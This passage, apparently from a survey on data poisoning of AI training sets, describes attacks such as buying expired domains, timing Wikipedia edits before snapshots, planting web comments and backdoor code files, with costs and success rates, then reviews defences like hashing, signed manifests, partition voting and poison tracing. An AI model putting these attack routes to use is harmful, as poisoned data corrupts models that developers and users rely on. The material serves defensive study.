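Here $d(u,v)$ is the number of links on the shortest route from host $u$ to host $v$, and a host that can't reach $v$ adds nothing to $v$'s score. A host scores highly if many others can reach it in a few steps.

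Central hosts do not reliably have better pages. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated a crawler limited to 10 percent of the available pages. When it started with the most central hosts, it found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as it did in random order, depending on the classifier used to measure quality. A crawler given each host's true quality would have found four to eight times as many. Preferring central hosts also cut the number of top-level domains (address endings such as .uk) from 422 to 223, so it would exclude much of the web outside the best-connected countries and communities.

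Experiments with trained models have had mixed results. *DataComp-LM* (2024) divided web text into five groups by PageRank, another link-based score, and trained models on each. All of these models did worse than one trained on a random sample. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained a model on equal amounts of text from the most and least central hosts. It averaged 41.4 percent on 23 tests, compared with 39.8 percent for a model trained on a random sample.

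None of these studies included poisoned data, but the ranking by Badoni and colleagues shows a problem with using centrality for security. Their examples of the most central hosts are Facebook, Google, YouTube, LinkedIn and the English Wikipedia. Four of the five consist largely of material that the public writes or uploads. Each page inherits its host's score, so a stranger's post on Facebook would get one of the highest scores on the web.

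### Buying a domain's good name

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) seems to have been the first paper to show how an outsider could poison large, widely used web datasets. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data.

One of their attacks targets collections of captioned images. The builders of these collections publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. If a domain's owner stops paying for it in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the builder and the user receive different content from the same address.

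They checked which domains had expired and what the available ones would cost. The table gives some of their results, and the figures in its last column are minimums.

| Dataset | Release | Images | On expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
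| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |

Older datasets are more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of it for under $1,000.

Controlling 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. In the cost formula $cn/k$, the cost $c$ of acquiring a trusted source is modest, and the number of items $k$ it can carry is very large.

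To check that such poison would work, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, all hosted on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They left the captions alone because someone who buys a domain can't change them. A model trained on the result misidentified the target image 60 percent of the time. In a separate test, the same number of images caused a safety filter to flag a harmless picture as indecent more than 90 percent of the time.

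The researchers also bought several expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

The researchers proposed that dataset builders publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Users would discard any image that didn't match. The builders of six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them, and the researchers added an optional check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

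The check also discards a lot of clean data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Many of the others had probably only been resized or saved in a different format. A looser check would keep those images, but an attacker could design poisoned images to pass it.

A hash fixes the content, so it works whoever owns the domain. A domain score lacks this protection because the buyer of an expired domain also acquires its reputation, which Carlini and colleagues call "residual trust". Other websites still link to the domain, and link rankings change slowly. Ostendorff compared host rankings up to 15 months apart and found correlations of at least 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. A buyer might therefore keep most of a domain's rank for a year or more, though Ostendorff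 did not examine expired domains separately.

A builder could use registration records to reset a domain's reputation whenever it changes hands. Carlini and colleagues used these records to look for past attacks on Conceptual Captions 3M. They found one domain with a new owner and changed images, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. Two more domains looked suspicious, but their original owners had only let the registrations lapse temporarily. Resetting reputations would therefore penalise some honest owners, but probably not many.

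Split-view poisoning does not work on Common Crawl's text, because the archive stores the pages themselves and someone who later buys a domain can't alter the old copies. The buyer can still publish poisoned pages on the domain before the next crawl. Hashes would not help there, because a new page has no trusted earlier version to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues concede that for the general web "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best".

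### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

An attacker can add text to a website without buying its domain if the site lets strangers write on it. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its good reputation depends on volunteers who usually undo vandalism within minutes. But most people who train models on Wikipedia use its official snapshots instead of the live site. A bad edit included in a snapshot stays there even after a volunteer corrects the article.

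Wikipedia made its snapshots on a regular schedule and copied the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they combined this with records of how quickly volunteers had reversed past edits, and estimated that a well-timed edit to the English Wikipedia had at least a 6.5 percent chance of getting into the snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

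At a 6.5 percent success rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 into a snapshot. Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that, as the researchers acknowledge. Making a few edits to carefully chosen articles is more realistic, particularly in language editions with few volunteers.

The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in a random order, which would make the timing unpredictable. They also suggested holding each snapshot for a while and applying any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Volunteers reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so a one-day hold would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth of its current level. The hold works like waiting before using new code, but a day is enough because so many people check Wikipedia. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation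 behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that they made either change.

Neither defence relies on Wikipedia's reputation as a website. Holding the snapshot requires Wikipedia to rate its editors individually, so that it can distinguish trusted ones from everyone else.

### Comments under other people's articles

Wikipedia makes up only about 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern training set. To reach the rest of the web, Graf and colleagues chose the comment sections under articles and blog posts. An attacker can use software to post comments on thousands of sites without owning or hacking any of them.

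A comment affects a model only if it reaches the training set. The researchers' method for estimating this, which they call HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{comment survives extraction})\times P(\text{page survives filtering})$$

To estimate the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4 percent.

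They then replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. The program Resiliparse extracted each page's readable text. It is meant to discard menus and other clutter, but it kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments.

Finally, they put the extracted pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8 percent of the pages. A check for English passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what remained. Together, the filters kept about 5.5 percent of the pages. The overall estimate is

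$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or 0.13 percent. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set.

The attacker has to post far fewer comments, because most of those attempts would be on pages with nowhere to comment, which software can skip. On pages with comments, the chance of inclusion is about 4 percent, so 250 inclusions would take about 6,300 comments.

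Other parts of the estimate favour the attacker. A page with comments may not let a stranger add one. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, the researchers found that only 84,429, or 23 percent, allowed comments without an account. For ethical reasons, they posted nothing on real websites, so the estimate doesn't allow for spam filters or owners who delete comments. An attacker also can't be sure that Common Crawl will visit a particular page again.

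A set of 250 comments may not have the same effect as the 250 gibberish documents in the earlier pretraining experiments, because those documents were much longer. A 37.5-word comment has only about 50 tokens. The planted comments were also normal sentences, and website owners would be more likely to delete gibberish.

The filters' results seem to have depended much more on the page than on the comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, not much more than the 5.5 percent for pages with planted ones. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival. A bad comment on a good article can therefore enter the training set, because the comment is only a small part of the text that the filter scores.

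### What the comments did to models

In the brand-preference experiments mentioned earlier, Graf and colleagues separately tested how poison affects models by adding it directly to the training data of models in five sizes. The poison for each pair of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, consisted of 40 handwritten questions and answers, repeated until they made up the intended share of the training tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations.

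The measure is how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
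| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, even the smallest share of poison, 0.001 percent, clearly affected the larger models. The effect grew with model size, but so did the number of poisoned tokens, because the researchers trained larger models on more text. At about 40 tokens per parameter, that share comes to roughly 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This fits the earlier evidence that the amount of poison matters more than its share.

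Fine-tuning removed most of the bias, especially in larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The remaining two or three points may be partly chance, because the researchers tested only 20 questions for each pair of companies. The 709-million-parameter model also ended up less biased with 0.1 percent poison than with 0.001 percent.

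The results in the table are for poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which would look odd in a comment section and be easy to filter out. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, the effect was almost as strong before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning it disappeared in the largest model.

The two halves of the study are less alarming together than either is alone. At 50 tokens per comment, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments in the training set. With a 4 percent chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to give the largest model a bias of 2.3 points after fine-tuning. To reach 0.1 percent of the tokens, they would have to post about 26 million. This is a rough calculation for one kind of attack, and a different planted behaviour might survive fine-tuning better.

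Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which can also remove poison. In the researchers' test, rewriting left gibberish intact in only 1.2 percent of pages and a trigger phrase in 6.7 percent, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent. Rewriting may therefore be a good defence against backdoors with strange triggers, though not against ordinary-looking falsehoods.

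### Why advertisements did not work

Websites also display advertisements from strangers, so an attacker could buy the space. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93 percent of the slots were empty, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

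The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. This time most of the slots filled, but 76 percent of them held the advertisement in a separate frame that the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but it came from Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray pieces of code, not from advertisers. The study did not cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a website's owner places directly, which the owner can check.

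Advertisements fail as a route for poison because their content comes from the advertiser's own address, and browsers protect websites by keeping it separate from the article. But a website stores comments in the same page as the article, so after extraction the comments and the article are a single piece of text with a single address.

A domain score can't separate a site's own text from text that strangers add. If a respected newspaper allows comments, the reporter's article and a stranger's comment beneath it get the same score. The problem is worse on sites that consist entirely of users' work. A score for github.com would give the prankster's teal heron files the same rating as Linux. Even among honest pages, according to Ostendorff, only about half of the variation in quality is between hosts, and the rest is between pages on the same host.

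Limiting how much text each domain can contribute would make it harder to poison training data through repositories, but it does little against poisoned comments, which are already spread over thousands of domains, with perhaps one on each. The limit would have to apply to each author, and the dataset builder usually can't tell who the authors are.

### Removing comments or rating their authors

The simplest defence would be to drop every page that has comments. By the researchers' count, this would remove about 3.4 percent of crawled pages, far less than the 69 percent of code that a five-star filter discards. Dropping only the pages that accept comments without an account would remove less than 1 percent, if the proportion in the separate count holds generally. An attacker could still open accounts on the remaining sites, but that takes more work. Most of the lost pages would be blogs,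 since 85 percent of the pages with comment systems used the blogging program WordPress.

A builder could instead keep the article and strip out the comments. Trafilatura, the extraction program used for FineWeb, has a setting that leaves comments out. But extraction programs make mistakes, and removing more text can damage the main content. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) gives examples of another program, jusText, deleting the code from programming tutorials.

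Stripping comments would also remove corrections to articles and useful answers from readers. The loss would be much greater on forums and question-and-answer sites, where strangers' posts are the main content. A builder would have to exempt these sites, and an attacker could post there instead. No published study seems to have measured how removing comments affects a model's performance or how much poison it would stop.

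Graf and colleagues suggest a more selective approach, in which the builder compares successive crawls of the same page and treats newly added comments as higher risk. This could catch a sudden campaign but would be less effective against comments on old, neglected blogs, where nobody is likely to delete them however long the builder waits.

Rating each author on a page would apply the rating to the person who wrote the text, but most comment sections provide little information about their authors. An open form usually records only the name the visitor typed, which could be anyone's. Facebook's comment system, which the researchers found on 19 percent of the pages in their count, requires an account in most cases, but a builder would need much more information than the page shows to judge that account. Giving unknown authors no weight would have nearly the same effect as removing all comments.

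Wikipedia is better suited to this approach because it publishes the history of every article. A builder could accept only text that had survived for a week, or that an established editor had written or reviewed. This would exclude some recent facts and some good corrections by newcomers that nobody had checked yet. A patient attacker could still become an established editor, much as Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils, or plant a falsehood subtle enough that no one removed it within the week.

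## Signing, grouping and tracing data by source

A star threshold or a domain score uses a file's source once, to decide whether the file enters the training set. A builder who records each file's source can also use that record during training, or later if something goes wrong. But the record is useful only if nobody has changed it or the files since the builder collected them.

### What a signed dataset proves

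Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe VAMP, a system that detects such changes. They adapted it from a system for authenticating published images, videos and audio clips. The creator of a dataset writes a manifest, which describes the dataset and includes a cryptographic hash of its data and labels, and signs it with a secret key. A certificate authority confirms who owns the key. Before training, a developer checks the signature, computes the hash of the downloaded copy and compares it with the one in the manifest. The manifest for a large dataset can hold a separate hash for each piece, so the developer can check the pieces in parallel.

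If everything matches, the developer has exactly the data that the creator signed, unless someone has stolen the key. This rules out changes by an insider or by someone who intercepted the download. Stokes and colleagues point out that people copy training data widely but rarely authenticate it with more than an old-fashioned MD5 hash on a website. If developers checked for the original creator's signature, signing would also defeat an attacker who republished a poisoned copy of a well-known dataset, which is one of the routes Wang and colleagues considered.

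The system is meant to prevent data poisoning, but it stops only poison added after the creator has signed. If a builder crawls GitHub, collects the teal heron files with everything else and signs the result, every check succeeds and the model still learns to print "quack". Requiring contributors to sign their own files wouldn't help, because the prankster can sign them too.

Signatures make a file's origin harder to forge, so a builder can safely group files by signing key.

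### Testing one source at a time

To look for poisoned data, the method in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) groups training data by origin, such as the sensor that recorded it or the account that posted it. For each group, it trains one model with the group and one without it, then tests both on a small set of trusted examples. If the model trained without the group does better, the method discards the whole group.

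An earlier method made the same comparison for individual data points. It has to retrain the model at least once for every point, and it can easily miss a single poisoned point because one point has little effect on the model. Removing all the data from one source at once makes that source's poison easier to detect.

The researchers simulated a network of sensors, some of which an attacker controlled. The attacker used these sensors to send only poisoned data, aiming to make a simple two-way classifier less accurate. The table shows the classifier's average accuracy when each sensor contributed 50 data points. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

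| Sensors the attacker controlled | No defence | Testing single points | Testing whole sensors | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Testing whole sensors worked much better than testing single points when the attacker controlled a fifth or more of the sensors, but it did worse than no defence at all when the attacker controlled only a tenth. This is probably because wrongly rejecting an honest sensor discards all of its data. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such false positives can do serious harm.

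They also proposed a version for builders who have no trusted examples. It trains on half of each group's data and tests on the other half. To measure a group's effect, it removes that group from both the training and test data, because the attacker's test examples would otherwise make the poisoned training data look useful. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training data alone appeared to lower accuracy from 82 to 78 percent. Removing it from the test data as well raised accuracy to 93 percent, which exposed the bad source.

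These attacks were meant to make the model perform worse, so removing the poison visibly improved it. But removing the prankster's files wouldn't improve a backdoored model's score on ordinary programming problems, so the test wouldn't reveal that the files were harmful. A builder could test for the backdoor only if they already knew what to look for.

The researchers also assume that sources don't work together. If two accounts each supply 250 poisoned files, and 250 are enough for a backdoor, removing either account leaves the backdoor in place, so the method would not identify either account as the source. Nobody could also retrain a large language model once for each of the 224 million projects in The Stack v3.

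### Letting separate models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage from poisoned examples without identifying them. They split the training set into $k$ parts, train a separate model on each, and have the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example alone determines which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example can't move any of the others.

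Each poisoned example therefore affects only one part, and so only one model's vote. Suppose the winning answer gets $n_1$ votes and the runner-up gets $n_2$. At worst, each poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After $\rho$ poisoned examples, the winner has at least $n_1-\rho$ votes and the runner-up at most $n_2+\rho$, so the answer can't change as long as

$$n_1-\rho > n_2+\rho, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \rho<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}.$$

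If 100 models vote 80 to 20, the answer is safe against any 29 added examples, whatever they contain. A thirtieth could produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it is equivalent to removing one example and adding another. With $k$ models, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee safety against more than about $k/2$ changes, so a stronger guarantee needs more models, each trained on less data.

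Levine and Feizi tested the method on two standard sets of small images. The last column of the table gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images could withstand while the vote remained correct.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
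| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, because the vote was usually wrong |

Digits are so easy to recognise that 20 images are enough to train a poor but useful model, and the vote corrects most of its mistakes. Photographs are harder to recognise, and with 250 models, each one learned so little that the guarantee was weaker than with 50 models.

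### Counting accounts instead of files

The guarantee above depends on the number of poisoned examples, which an attacker can easily increase. A builder could instead assign files to parts by hashing the name of the account that published them. All of an account's files would then go into the same part, so the account could change only one vote however many files it published. The same formula would apply, with $\rho$ as the number of hostile accounts.

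Suppose the builder trains 100 models and takes a majority vote of their outputs, and an attacker publishes 25,000 poisoned files from one account. If the builder splits the data among the models by file, each model gets about 250 poisoned files, which may be enough to plant a backdoor in all 100. Splitting by account instead puts all 25,000 in one model's training data, and the other 99 models outvote it.

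*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to federated learning, in which many phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. A guarantee that covers only a limited number of poisoned examples is useless there, because one hostile participant can poison any number of its own. *FLCert* assigned participants to groups by hashing their user IDs, which nobody can change after registration, and trained a separate model for each group. In a test with 1,000 participants and 500 groups, a vote among the models was guaranteed to classify 81 percent of handwritten digits correctly even if 100 participants were hostile.

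Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can simulate many phones on one powerful computer. The guarantee on GitHub also depends on how hard it is to run a Sybil attack. In the earlier example of an 80 to 20 vote, 30 accounts would be enough to exceed the guarantee. The attack might still fail, because some accounts would land in the same part and each would need enough poison to corrupt the model trained on its part.

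If honest users copy a poisoned file into their own projects, the file spreads to other parts of the data under their names. The builder would have to remove duplicates before splitting the data.

### Why large models can't easily vote

A builder would need at least 501 models to guarantee an answer against 250 hostile accounts, even if all the models agreed. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens 501 ways leaves about 520 million for each model. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, each model would have 26 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest model in the web comment experiments.

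Training these small models would take far less computing power than training the large one, so the main problem is their quality. Five hundred weak models can outvote a poisoned one, but voting can't produce a difficult program that none of them could write. If the builder made every model full size, each would still have only a small share of the data to learn from, and generating each word of an answer would require running all 501.

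Better engineering may not remove this trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoned data any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting among models that need as little training data as possible comes within a constant factor of that limit.

Fine-tuning is more promising because every model can start from the same pretrained model instead of learning the language from its own small share of the data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the method to this stage. The guarantee had to change because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token is useless if the attacker can change the third.

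They also distinguish between changing an answer and forcing a particular one. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for "water", 35 for "vinegar" and 5 for "ammonia". An attacker can change the answer to "vinegar", which may be harmless, by moving 13 votes. To make "ammonia" win, the attacker has to take votes from both of the others and needs 29. A developer worried about one dangerous output can therefore get a stronger guarantee than one who wants to prevent any change.

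Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that some of an agent's tool calls would withstand changes to up to 0.5 percent of the dataset. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent. Training added little overhead, but running all the models for every answer remains slow. They reduced the delay by fine-tuning only part of each model, which weakened the guarantee.

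Voting at this stage does not protect against a backdoor from pretraining, because every voter would inherit it. But it might suit fine-tuning data that a developer buys from known workers. Splitting the data by worker would limit each worker to one vote, and a worker with a contract and a bank account is harder to fake than a GitHub user.

### Limiting what one account can contribute

A builder training a single model can also limit each account's influence by capping the number of files taken from each. Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned files and each of the attacker's accounts has a 10 percent chance of passing the builder's screening.

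If all 250 files come from one account, the attack succeeds one time in ten. If the builder accepts only one file per account, the attacker needs 250 accounts, and about 25 of their files get through, usually between 15 and 35. The average is the same in both cases, but 25 files are too few for this attack, and the chance that all 250 get through is practically zero.

An attacker who knows about the limit can open more accounts. The table shows how many they would need for a 95 percent chance of getting at least 250 files into the dataset.

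| Limit per account | Accounts that must pass | Accounts the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 29 |
| 10 files | 25 | About 330 |
| 1 file | 250 | About 2,750 |

These numbers assume that each account passes or fails the screening independently, which wouldn't be true under a fixed rule if the attacker set up every account in the same way. If all 250 accounts were identical, they would all pass or all fail, so the attacker would have a 10 percent chance of getting all 250 files through, the same as with one account. The limit would then only force the attacker to set up more accounts. A builder could make the results more independent by choosing accounts partly at random, though that would also exclude honest ones.

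The builder also has to know which account each file came from and apply the limit per account rather than per repository, since one account can own many repositories. This works badly for large shared projects such as Linux, where thousands of people may have written the code and a limit of ten files would be absurdly low. Counting by commit author would solve that problem, but anyone can forge an author's name on an unsigned commit.

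A low limit would also discard a lot of legitimate code, because a few large repositories can hold much of a corpus, as in the one Schuster and colleagues used. Higher limits for accounts with longer records would reduce the loss.

### Reputable sources as a clean reference

Many poison detectors need a small set of examples that the builder knows to be clean. Some compare the rest of the training data with this set, and others use it to test or repair a finished model. The builder could draw the set from reputable sources, such as a few hundred files from long-established projects, and use it to help check everyone else's code. The builder would then not have to exclude code just because its author is unknown.

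Some defences against poisoning rely on a set of clean data, which can be small but has to be almost entirely free of poison. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added poison to the clean sets used by five published defences for image classifiers.

| Defence | Poison in the clean set | Measure | With a clean set | With the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
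| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Skill at recognising poisoned models (50 is chance) | 99.92 | 62.78 |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy despite wrong labels | 91.18% | 81.84% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic decline with less than 1 percent poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, repeat the claim for all five defences, but only I-BAU failed with less than 1 percent. Two others failed at exactly 1 percent, Neural Cleanse was tested with 3 percent, and MW-Net still did better than no defence with 20 percent. The code filter by Yuan and colleagues was similarly fragile.

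Checking the clean set by eye may not help. Han and colleagues write that 48 professional annotators in the earlier study missed over 86 percent of poisoned images with subtle changes and correct labels, which is close to chance.

Reputable sources help much more when poison is common than when it is rare. If 250 files in a corpus of 100 million are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 in 400 chance of containing any, so the builder hardly needs reputable sources. Naming those sources publicly could even help an attacker choose which projects to target. In a fine-tuning set with 1 percent poison, however, a random sample of just 100 examples has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one poisoned example.

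META-SIFT finds clean examples automatically by looking for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part does badly on the other, which tends to separate clean data from poison. It selected only clean examples under a wide range of attacks. But it relies on the poison differing statistically from normal data, and a plausible insecure default may barely differ.

Han and colleagues instead give their detector a few confirmed poisoned examples along with the clean ones. On a set of photographs, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2 percent of the training data. But the poisoned examples must come from the same attack, so somebody has to find the first ones.

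### Tracing a bad output to its source

One way to find poisoned training files is to work backwards from the model's malicious output. CodeTracer, a tool built by Gao and colleagues, starts from a user's report of a malicious code completion and searches the fine-tuning data for the files responsible.

First, a language model writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, including ways to disguise it. CodeTracer then shortlists the 500 training files with code most similar to the reported completion. It compares code function by function, since the harmful part may be only a few lines of a long file. Finally, the language model checks each shortlisted file for the same unsafe behaviour.

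The researchers tested CodeTracer on eight attacks, including those of Schuster, Aghakhani, Yan and their colleagues, with three kinds of vulnerability. In most tests, they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3 percent of the poisoned files, while an older tracing method, from *Poison Forensics* (2021), missed between 17 and 89 percent in the same tests. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had found, the attacks succeeded on no more than 3 percent of prompts. Tracing one completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

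CodeTracer's false-positive rate was close to zero, but there were so many clean files that false positives could still outnumber poisoned files. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, which was twice the number of poisoned files in the dataset but still few enough for a person to check.

Stored metadata would make this check easier. Suppose a programmer reports an unexpected "quack", and the tool flags 60 files. If 20 come from one account opened a month before the crawl, and the other 40 come from 40 long-established accounts, the builder can start with the new account and examine everything else from it, including files with a different trigger that nobody has reported. *Poison Forensics* also points out that traced examples combined with provenance records can lead to the source of an attack.

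Reputation is more reliable here than in a filter. The builder already has evidence of an attack, so they can treat new accounts as suspicious without rejecting millions of honest newcomers. The metadata would be less helpful if the attacker had spread the files over hundreds of accounts, which a limit per account encourages. The builder would have to look for other links between the accounts, such as similar creation dates or stars from the same users.

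The builder has to save this information when collecting the data, because the attacker can later delete the account. The records should cover every copy of a file, including those that deduplication removed, since the copy in the dataset often comes from a project that didn't write it. A signed manifest would show whether anyone had changed the records since. Stokes and colleagues also record links between datasets and models, which would let a developer trace a poisoned file to every model trained on it.

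Tracing works only if someone notices the bad output and reports it, which is unlikely if the insecure code looks normal or the trigger is rare. Gao and colleagues also assume that reports are honest. An attacker could invent a bad completion that resembles a rival's code and have the rival's files removed, so they recommend that a person review each report.

Deleting the poisoned files doesn't repair a model that has already been trained on them. A developer can usually afford to repeat a small fine-tuning run without those files, but repeating a large model's pretraining would be extremely expensive.
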